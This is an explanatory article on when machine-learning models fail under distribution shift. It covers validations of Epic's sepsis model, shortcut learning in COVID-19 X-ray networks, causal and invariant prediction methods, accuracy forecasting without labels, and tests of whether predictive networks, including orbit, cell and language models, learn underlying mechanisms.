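Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software, supplies hospitals with a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the first version on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

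*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), by Wong, Otles and colleagues, tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays. The model's AUC-ROC was 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. MedCity News (2021) interpreted 0.63 as the share of patients the model classified correctly, which AUC-ROC does not measure.

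The alerts were not much use. According to study figures quoted by Patient Safety Solutions, the model detected 33 percent of sepsis cases and raised no alert for 83 percent of patients without sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of stays, so the model raised alerts for 0.07 × 0.33 + 0.93 × 0.17 = 18 percent of all patients, and about one in eight of those had sepsis. The model detected only 7 percent of the sepsis cases that clinicians had missed.

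Michigan also used a different test from Epic's, so we can't tell from the two AUC figures how much of the gap comes from distribution shift and how much from the test. One of the researchers, quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which his team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The Michigan team also discarded scores from after a clinician had already intervened, because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the order is a good predictor of a sepsis diagnosis but useless as a warning. A test that counts such predictions will make the model look better than one that doesn't, even on the same patients.

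Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs for this version ranging from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83.

### The second version, at four health systems

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it across 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The old version, which ran silently, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better at every site.

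| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC-ROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The same score means different things in different places, even after local training. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60 percent of its cases.

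Wong and colleagues offer several explanations for the variation. Sepsis that patients already have when they arrive is easier to predict than sepsis that starts on a ward. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, whose patients are more complicated. Both explanations fit, but these two systems also have the most sepsis and the fewest cases from the emergency department, so data from four sites aren't enough to separate the causes.

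The study includes one good example of people knowing when a model will fail. Epic's own tests found that scores from a patient's first hour were highly variable if no blood count was available, so Epic tells hospitals to ignore them. The warning is useful, but it rules out the model for some patients with sepsis. At Michigan, 30 percent of these patients met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the model had no reliable score for them. At Emory, 10 percent did. The developers could find this problem by looking at where the scores were unstable, without a causal model.

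A patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. An alert can therefore help produce the diagnosis that makes it count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced, which is some reassurance.

### X-ray models that read the labels

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated why neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays had such impressive published results. They made further progress on the question of cause because they could alter a model's inputs and run it again.

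DeGrave and colleagues built their training data in the usual way. They took X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from a US hospital's collection of 112,120 images, and X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from a collection of 408 images that people had gathered largely from figures in scientific publications. In such data, any systematic difference between the two sources predicts the disease perfectly. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the original ones, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

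DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better. The Spanish positives came from laboratory tests, so their X-rays may often have shown no sign of the disease. But the drop remained when the researchers kept the positive label only for images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

Radiographers put a small marker on an X-ray to show left or right, and its style differed between the sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. A rise of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted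 risk.

These edits show that the output depended on the marker and the shoulders, at least in the images tested, but they don't show how much of the drop in Spain each caused.

A model can also pass an external test by using shortcuts. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If COVID-19 were more common in men at both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut and keep its accuracy after the move. DeGrave and colleagues infer that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance, by adding the half that disappeared in Spain to an unmeasured amount that shortcuts preserved. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that such shortcuts aren't always a problem. A model can rely on a feature for as long as a hidden common cause affects both that feature and the outcome in the same way everywhere.

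A drop in performance at a new site shows that the model fails there, but several causes could explain the drop. Good performance shows even less about what the model has learned. Predicting the next failure requires some idea of which patterns will still hold at the next site.

### Searching for patterns that stay the same

One approach is to compare several places in advance and use only the patterns they share. If mechanisms stay the same when conditions change, a model that uses all the direct causes of the outcome and nothing else should remain correct in a new hospital, even if the patient mix or the doctors' habits change.

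Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and colleagues published in 2016, turns this into a procedure. In an invented example, two hospitals each have a ward for high-risk patients. At both, a weak immune system raises the risk of sepsis from 25 to 75 percent. At hospital 1, 60 percent of the patients have a weak immune system, and at hospital 2, 40 percent do. Doctors at hospital 1 order antibiotics for 90 percent of the patients who turn out to have sepsis and for 10 percent of the others. At hospital 2, these figures are 80 and 20 percent.

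| Sepsis among | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 55% | 45% |
| Patients with antibiotics ordered | 92% | 77% |
| Patients with weak immunity | 75% | 75% |
| Patients with both | 96% | 92% |

The procedure tests, for every possible set of features, including the empty set, whether the outcome depends on those features in the same way at every hospital. It keeps only the features that appear in all the sets that pass. Here only the set containing immunity alone passes, so the procedure correctly identifies immunity as a cause of sepsis.

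Someone who pooled the two hospitals' records would predict from the antibiotic orders, because that rule is right 85 percent of the time and immunity alone is right only 75 percent of the time. But at a third hospital that orders antibiotics for a random half of its patients, the antibiotic rule's accuracy falls to 50 percent, while the accuracy of predicting from immunity stays at 75 percent.

The procedure also needs hospitals that differ in the right ways. If both had the same share of patients with weak immunity, their overall sepsis rates would match too. The empty set would then pass, so no feature would be in every passing set and the procedure would return nothing. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that in practice the procedure often returns nothing or only a few of the causes.

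Testing every set of features is impractical for an X-ray, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and the number of sets is astronomical. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead trains a network to compute a summary Φ of the input, and requires that the same final rule, applied to Φ, be the best possible in every training environment. On the invented ward, the best rule that uses both features shifts the log odds of sepsis up or down by log 9 = 2.2 for antibiotics at hospital 1, but by log 4 = 1.4 at hospital 2, so no single weight is best at both. The best weight for immunity is log 3 = 1.1 at both hospitals, so a summary that drops the antibiotics satisfies the condition.

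In practice, the method minimises

Σₑ [ *R*ₑ(Φ) + λ · (∂*R*ₑ(*w* · Φ) / ∂*w* at *w* = 1)² ],

where *R*ₑ is the average error in environment *e*. The derivative measures how much that environment would gain from scaling the prediction up or down. If it is zero everywhere, no environment wants a different scale. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to get there.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation on images of handwritten digits. They coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 90 percent of the time in one training set, 80 percent in another and 10 percent in the test set, while shape matched it 75 percent of the time in all three. A model trained the standard way classified 17 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 67 percent for one trained with invariant risk minimisation.

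Causal predictors have a mathematical guarantee about their worst-case error, which Nastl and Hardt state in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). If the features include every direct cause of the outcome and the mechanism for the outcome stays fixed, the causal predictor has the smallest possible maximum error over arbitrarily large interventions on the features. Because the guarantee covers only the worst case, a causal predictor can be less accurate than another model at a hospital where little has changed.

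### Tests against ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that researchers who reported gains from such methods had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Choosing settings is difficult because a developer can't tune a method on the new domain without seeing data that was supposed to be new. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for this choice. They built a common testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three selection rules. When they implemented it carefully, ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data, matched the best published results. Nastl and Hardt add that none of the methods in those experiments, including invariant risk minimisation, systematically beat ordinary training.

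That could mean the algorithms fail to find the causal features, so Nastl and Hardt picked the features by hand. They took 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains, and consulted research and a medical practitioner to sort the features. They called a feature "causal" if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. The "arguably causal" set adds features that both affect the outcome and are affected by it, and features whose effect is only plausible. For diabetes, education and past smoking are causal, while obesity is arguably causal because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure is "anti-causal" because diabetes raises the risk of it.

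The main comparison covered 42,000 models, from decision-tree ensembles to deep networks, each tested on its training domains and on a new one. Models that used all features had the best accuracy on both in all 16 tasks, up to error bars. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the causal-only models did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

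What Nastl and Hardt call the shift gap, the accuracy in the new domain minus the accuracy in the old one, is more relevant to knowing when a model will fail. If this gap were always near zero, a developer could predict a model's accuracy in a new domain from its test results in the old one, even if that accuracy were modest. In seven tasks, the models with all features had a significantly smaller gap than the causal ones, although causal predictors should be good at keeping it small. The causal models had a clearly smaller gap only for hospital mortality, which they achieved by predicting the majority answer every time.

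In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Nastl and Hardt could run causal training methods on eight tasks, and these methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes from data mostly found none. One classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

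Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, slides for a 2026 machine-learning conference, report a new comparison with the same three kinds of feature set. These are the accuracies in the new domain, in percent:

| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (protects the worst-off group) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
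| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx (evens out error across domains) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The strict causal features again perform worst in every row. Unlike in the original study, the arguably causal features perform slightly better than the full feature set for three of the five methods. Invariant risk minimisation does eight points worse than an ordinary neural network when both use the full set.

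*When Shift Happens* (2025), the paper behind the slides, attributes this to hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the features and the outcome and differs between places. In the hospital examples, that factor was severity. A feature that doesn't cause death can still carry information about severity, and a model that leaves out the feature loses that information. The paper proves that under such shifts a good predictor has to learn relationships specific to each environment, which is nearly the opposite of what invariant methods do.

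Bad measurement has a similar effect. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) shows that when measurements of a cause are noisy, a model compensates by giving weight to non-causal features. For example, if a hospital records smoking only as yes or no, a model can use a chronic cough as a rough indicator of how much the patient smoked.

### Were the features really causal?

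In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relation to the outcome changes between domains. They looked at the three tasks in which models using only causal features had done worst compared with models using all features. Many of the features whose relation to the outcome changed most were ones that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in the income-prediction task. For many non-causal features, the relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded factors were interfering, so Nastl and Hardt's study had not tested the theory's prediction.

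Nastl and Hardt had anticipated some of this. They removed the causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random feature sets per task. Almost none of these sets beat using all features. The exception was a task that predicts whether students answer questions correctly. Models did better on it without the feature for the skill being tested, even though that feature is almost certainly a cause of whether students answer correctly.

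This rules out a single wrong label as the cause of the result, but it is weaker evidence against several wrong labels at once. The income task has 23 features, which give about 8.4 million possible feature sets, so 500 is a tiny sample. The task on lead in children's blood has only seven features and 128 possible sets, so 500 random draws would cover most of them.

Hidden factors are a harder objection to answer, because no choice among the recorded features can remove them. But they don't help the case for causal predictors in practice, because a developer with a spreadsheet of recorded features and a good knowledge of the field is in the same position as Nastl and Hardt.

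The theory also risks becoming unfalsifiable if a feature is judged non-causal whenever its effect changes between places, because causal features are then stable by definition. Place of birth may well affect income everywhere, but by different amounts in different labour markets. Nastl and Hardt make this argument with class sizes, noting that smaller classes may have improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California. Mechanisms can also differ between places, in which case even a complete and correct list of causes won't give a stable predictor.

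### Were the shifts too small?

Another reply is that the shifts were too mild to show the benefit of causal features. In the four tasks that Nastl and Hardt plot in their main text, accuracy fell by roughly one to eight percentage points in the new domain, a small drop compared with that of the X-ray networks. This fits Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, in which causal features predict better only after a strong shift.

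An experiment by Machlanski and colleagues makes it possible to say how strong. They generate data from

*y* = *ax* + *s* **b** · **r** + noise,

where *x* is the causal feature and **r** a list of non-causal ones. During training *s* is 1. When *s* was still 1 in the test data, the model with all features won. When *s* was −1, so that the relation with **r** had reversed, the model with *x* alone won.

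If *x* and **r** are independent and each has an average of zero, the crossover point follows from the equation. The full model has learned **b** and makes an extra error of (1 − *s*) **b** · **r**. The causal model leaves out **r** and makes an extra error of *s* **b** · **r**. The full model is better when (1 − *s*)² is smaller than *s*², which is true for any *s* above one half. So leaving out a non-causal pattern helps a developer only if the pattern loses more than half its strength.

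The experiment supports the reply about size, but it provides less evidence about causes. If the equation is read as a causal model, **r** is also a cause of *y*. The experiment shows that stable features outperform unstable ones, but not that the stable features are the causes, which is the point in dispute. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) warns that features can be the same across domains and still be spurious.

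Many constructed tests that favour causal methods use shifts as drastic as reversing a correlation between the training and test data. In one test from *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), an attribute matches the label in 90 to 100 percent of the training cases and in none of the test cases, before noise is added to the labels. Differences between hospitals are rarely that large, although the X-ray sources came close, since a marker that identified COVID-19 almost perfectly in the training data was uninformative about the disease in the data from Spain.

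Some evidence from natural shifts favors using causal information. *CAFE* (2026) presents a system that uses an approximate causal graph as a loose guide for building new features out of old ones. Under artificial shifts, it lost a quarter to a third as much performance as the best systems guided by correlations. On US census survey data, it kept 91 to 95 percent of its performance when it moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of those three moves, one of the rival systems did worse than the raw features. These are the developers' own results, and the comparison is with other ways of building features. They don't contradict Nastl and Hardt, because the system treats the graph as a hint and can also use features that aren't causes.

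Nastl and Hardt themselves say that causal methods may help predict pneumonia deaths outside hospital. This is the asthma problem, since the care that produced the pattern is completely absent there.

If a hospital can collect outcomes for a few of its own patients, it doesn't have to decide in advance which kind of shift it faces. Kostin and colleagues study a method for linear models in which a developer uses whatever causal knowledge is available to list candidate feature sets, trains one model per set on the large old dataset, and uses the new patients' data to choose among the models. The procedure first drops any model that is clearly worse than one trained on the new patients alone. It then repeatedly averages the remaining models and drops those too far from the average.

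If the best candidate beats the others by a margin Δ in squared error, the number of new patients needed to identify it grows as log(number of candidates) / Δ. With eight candidates and a margin of 0.02, that is about 100 patients, ignoring constant factors. Simply picking the candidate with the best score could take log(8) / Δ², or about 5,000. Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably identify the best candidate with many fewer patients than their procedure needs. Large shifts produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when a lot has changed, and it helps even if it is incomplete.

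### Forecasting accuracy without any outcomes

Several methods try to forecast a model's accuracy at a new site without waiting for patients' outcomes. They use only the new patients' data and require no causal knowledge.

The simplest way to forecast a model's accuracy in a new place is to average its confidence on cases there. This average should match its accuracy if the model is calibrated, but networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) corrects for this with a confidence threshold. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 held-out cases right at its old hospital. The threshold is set so that exactly 900 of those cases exceed it. If only 700 of 1,000 cases at a new hospital exceed it, the method forecasts 70 percent accuracy there. In the paper's experiments, the forecasts were two to four times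 as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Another source of information is how often two copies of a network, trained from different random starting points, give different answers. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang et al., 2022) explains why this disagreement rate can equal the error rate. If 80 percent of a group of patients have sepsis, and each copy independently predicts sepsis for 80 percent of the group, the two copies disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of the patients. Each copy is also wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent of them.

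This match between disagreement and error depends on the copies being right on average about how common sepsis is. If only half of such patients have sepsis at a new hospital, the unchanged copies still disagree on 32 percent of them but are wrong about 50 percent.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek and colleagues described a way to estimate accuracy after a shift in the data that can work despite some miscalibration. Across many image datasets, models that are more accurate on the original data are also more accurate after a shift, and plotting one accuracy against the other gives nearly a straight line. The rates at which pairs of models agree follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require outcomes, so a developer can draw that line and use it to estimate the new accuracy. But Miller and colleagues, who described the line for accuracy in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021),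 found a much weaker pattern for some artificial image distortions and for tissue slides from different hospitals.

None of these methods can detect a change in accuracy when the new patients' recorded features look the same as before, because they compute their forecasts from those features. For the asthmatics at hospital B in the original example, each method would forecast 93 percent accuracy, the model's figure at hospital A, when the true figure is 79 percent. Garg and colleagues prove that without assumptions about the shift, no method can identify the new accuracy from unlabelled data.

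The error soon shows up in patient outcomes. Among the first 100 asthmatics at hospital B, the model predicts about seven deaths, give or take two or three, but about 21 would occur. This is why Wong and colleagues tell hospitals to validate the sepsis model on their own patients. If the hospital records the scores at first without acting on them, the check only takes time. But if it has already been sending asthmatics home on the model's advice, that advice will have caused some of the deaths that reveal the error.

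## Tests of whether accurate predictors learn mechanisms

Models trained only to predict might still learn mechanisms if they have far more data than any hospital has. A mechanism is often the shortest description of a large set of observations, so a network that has to predict millions of them accurately might end up using it. Ordinary predictive training would then produce explanatory models, and the remaining problem would be to extract the explanation. Researchers have mostly tested this in domains where they already know the mechanism, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether a network has learned it.

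### A network trained on orbits

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*:

*F* = *G* *m*₁ *m*₂ / *r*².

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can match Kepler at predicting orbits has also learned Newton's law of gravitation.

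They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of all the bodies at intervals of a week or six months. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. Its input contained no masses, velocities or forces. On new solar systems, its squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

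To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small new dataset) to output the gravitational force on a planet. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1 percent of the points. A network that already used forces to predict positions should need only a few examples to learn to output them, but this network's forces at the other points were poor. A crude method that averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled points did well, although it had access to the true masses and velocities.

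They repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and had a program search for a formula that matched the network's output. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)). Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. For the crude method's output, the program found Newton's law all five times.

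Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks keep only the distinctions required for the next prediction. In their tests, networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello nearly always proposed a legal next move. When the researchers fine-tuned these networks to output the whole board, the resulting board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. This matters for knowing when a model will fail, because a network that treats two situations as the same can't indicate that they will later turn out differently.

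### What the force test assumes

The test assumes that a network that had learned Newton's law would store something like a force, and that a little fine-tuning would get the network to output it. Either assumption could be false. A network could compute positions correctly without ever computing the force as a separate quantity.

The comparison with the crude method is also somewhat unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass hardly affects its orbit and so can't be worked out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. In the first test, they rescaled the forces so that only their direction and relative size mattered. In the second, they supplied two correct values for every test system, which is enough to fix the unknown constant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the mass ratio can be worked out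 from their motion. The formula search still returned an incorrect law, *F* ∝ *m*₁ / *e*ʳ.

The network's force outputs were wrong, but the five strange formulas don't show that it had five laws of gravity. A formula search always returns a formula, so it may have fitted a different one to each of five samples of bad predictions.

A bad score on a test of this kind doesn't prove that a network has no knowledge of the mechanism. In their Othello experiments, Vafa and colleagues also used a probe in which they gave every board a random label, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, and checked whether it labeled identical boards alike and different boards differently. A transformer trained on Othello scored no better than an untrained one at the first task (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect) and worse at the second (0.62 against 0.84). But when the researchers trained both to say which player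 had more tiles, the Othello-trained transformer was right 96 percent of the time and the other 75 percent, so it had learned something useful about the board that the probe didn't detect. Across types of network, however, they found that better probe scores tended to go with better performance on such tasks.

### Ellipses, forces and springs

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the rounding. The network treated the 7,000 coordinate values as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which ones were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the published network's internal map of positions showed a circular orbit as four fuzzy clouds. A network is unlikely to find an inverse-square law without accurate distances.

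They then trained networks on unrounded coordinates and varied how many past positions the network could use. To see what each network represented, they used *R*², where 1 is perfect, to measure how well a linear formula could predict a quantity from the network's internal activity.

| Past positions available | *R*² for forces | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
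| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions had become a Kepler, which fits an ellipse to the past and continues it. The network with two positions had become a Newton. The reason is visible in the equation of motion. Over a short interval Δ*t*,

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*) (Δ*t*)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network given only two positions cannot fit an ellipse, so it has to compute the acceleration.

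This shows that a transformer can learn forces, but the researchers had to know the relevant physics beforehand. They chose two positions because Newton's equation needs two. Two positions were also enough only because every star in their data had the same mass. When the masses differ, as in the data of Vafa and colleagues, two positions don't determine the acceleration.

The ellipse-fitting network predicted better than the force-based one, which is the more troubling result for the idea that prediction leads to explanation. It averages over many positions, so noise affects it less. A developer who picked the network with the lowest error would have picked the one that represented forces less well. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based kind would predict well in situations far outside its training data, but they did not test this.

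Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closer to doing so. They kept the rounded coordinates and changed the training in several ways, then fine-tuned each network on 25 correct forces per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted forces, with 1 for the correct direction and 0 for a direction at right angles to it. Plain next-position training scored 0.34. The best of nine versions scored 0.54. It used coordinates relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its internal representation of a planet would change from one moment to the next. Its original training used no force labels. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41.

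The version that scored best on forces again didn't forecast best under ordinary conditions, where another version had less than half its squared error. But it did best on very elongated orbits and on much longer forecasts. This is some evidence that a model closer to the mechanism stays more accurate when conditions change. The evidence is weak because the force scores come from a single training run, the training data also included such elongated orbits, and the extra objective improved ordinary forecasts in only three of five runs.

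Sometimes no method can recover the mechanism from the data. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026) point out in *The Dynamics of Discoverability* that gravity and a spring can produce the same circular orbit. At distance *r* from a star of mass *M*, gravity produces an acceleration of *GM*/*r*² and a spring produces *kr*. On a circle of radius *R*, these are equal if *k* = *GM*/*R*³, so no amount of data from that circle can distinguish the two laws. At 2*R*, however, gravity falls to a quarter of its strength and the spring's pull doubles, so the wrong law would give an acceleration that is off by a factor of eight.

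In experiments with a simple model of the atmosphere, Gallo and colleagues fitted equations that contained none of the true terms. On two of five trajectories from one regime, these equations predicted the held-out data perfectly. They also describe a way to check, from a list of candidate terms and a matrix computed from the observed states, whether some combination of the terms is invisible in the data. A system could run this check before it learned anything and, if so, report that the data cannot settle which equations are correct. Someone has to write down the list, as with the causal graphs in the hospital examples, and the check cannot detect terms missing from it.

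### Models of the cell

Nobody knows the full mechanism in biology, but experiments can check parts of it. Some genes regulate others by turning their activity up or down. Single-cell foundation models such as Geneformer and scGPT learn from measurements of gene activity in millions of cells. Their developers have suggested using the models' attention weights, which set how much the network draws on one gene when it processes another, to infer which genes regulate others. This could mislead, because two genes can be active together when a third regulates both. A network that only has to predict activity can use either of the two to predict the other, without any information about the third.

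*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested Geneformer's attention weights against interventions on genes. The main dataset covers more than 640,000 cells from one cell line, in which experimenters had used a technique called CRISPRi to turn down 2,024 genes one at a time. If the attention weights reflect regulation, the genes they link to a given gene should be the ones that respond when that gene is turned down.

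Across 280 such interventions, the attention weights identified the responding genes with an AUC-ROC of 0.704. Simple correlation between the activity of two genes, computed from a single dataset, scored 0.703. A much cruder method, which ranks genes by how much their activity varies from cell to cell, scored 0.88. That ranking is the same whichever gene the experimenters turn down, so a model can do well on this test without any information about which genes regulate which.

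Kendiukhov then combined three such properties of individual genes, which gave a score of 0.895. Adding the attention weights changed it by −0.0004. In retinal cells, attention did beat correlation, by 0.75 to 0.66, but it again added almost nothing to the properties of individual genes.

The last test switched off some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads, the units that compute these weights. Switching off the 50 heads whose weights best matched a database of known gene regulation made no significant difference to the score. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it slightly, from 0.704 to 0.697. The heads that best matched known regulation were therefore no more important than the others for this task.

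These results concern the attention weights, and the network may store information about regulation elsewhere. The test also doesn't isolate direct regulation, because genes can respond indirectly, through other genes. Kendiukhov concedes that the study has no decisive positive control, a case in which the same procedure recovers a causal structure biologists already know. Without one, the null result could be partly due to a fault in the procedure.

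Studying more than the attention weights has given broadly similar results. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, switched off internal features of Geneformer and scGPT and traced the effects through later layers. When checked against CRISPRi experiments, the resulting circuits had the direction of the effect right 56.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

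*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) reports that circuits extracted from another model, Cell2Sentence, correspond to real biological mechanisms. This conclusion is more favourable, but both results can be right, because matching known biology is an easier standard than predicting an intervention. Geneformer's attention weights also matched known regulation fairly well, with an AUC-ROC of up to 0.75 in its later layers, but they didn't help predict interventions.

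Biologists ultimately need the whole model to predict what an intervention will do, regardless of where it stores the knowledge. Posner and colleagues cite a study in which single-cell foundation models did not outperform simpler baselines at predicting the effects of interventions. Protein models offer a more encouraging example, which they also cite: researchers have found internal features that match binding sites and recurring structural patterns. They argue that explaining a model is different from explaining the world, because no method can extract a mechanism that the model never learned.

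### Recalled causes and unfamiliar graphs

Language models learn from text that states causes explicitly. Medical textbooks list asthma as a risk factor, and journals report the results of randomised trials. A language model can therefore answer questions about interventions correctly without having worked out the answers itself. Matej Zečević and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models do this, and called them "causal parrots" that may talk about causality but are not causal.

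A model that only repeats causal claims from text can still be useful. In the pneumonia project, a model that repeated the textbook would have flagged the asthma rule as suspicious, roughly as the doctors did. People also learn most of what they know about causes from others. Such a model has trouble when the cause isn't in any text, such as one hospital's unwritten habit of withholding intensive care from its most severe cases.

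To test whether a model is reasoning or remembering, testers need questions whose answers can't have been in its training data. Zhijing Jin and colleagues generated such questions automatically from causal graphs for CLadder, a benchmark they published in 2023. The following example is invented but similar. Half of a population has quilm. Of those with quilm, 90 percent drell and 80 percent get vosk. Of the rest, 10 percent drell and 20 percent get vosk. Drelling has no effect on vosk. If everyone drelled, what percentage of the population would get vosk?

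One test poses a causal question in made-up words, so that a model cannot answer from memory. Suppose half of all people have quilm, and vosk occurs in 80 percent of people with quilm and 20 percent of people without it, whether or not they drell. Of the people who drell, 90 percent have quilm. The model must say what percentage of people would get vosk if everyone were made to drell. The correct answer is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 percent, because making people drell does not give them quilm. A model that confuses association with causation will answer 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 percent, which is the rate among people who already drell. A tester can then put the same causal graph and numbers into familiar words, or into words that contradict common knowledge, such as a world in which smoking is harmless. A model that reasons from the graph should do equally well on all versions. If it does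 much better when the story agrees with common knowledge, it is relying on recall.

Corr2Cause, another early benchmark from Jin and colleagues, instead tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of which variables correlate. The language models of the time did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning raised their scores, but the gains largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. These results are dated because they predate models that reason at length before answering.

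Recall is still a problem with newer models, particularly in tests that use real causal graphs. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) checked whether language models could reconstruct widely used benchmark graphs from memory, since exact reproduction is hard to explain by reasoning. Based on the results, the paper questions whether these benchmarks measure causal reasoning at all and calls for new ones that cannot have leaked into the training data.

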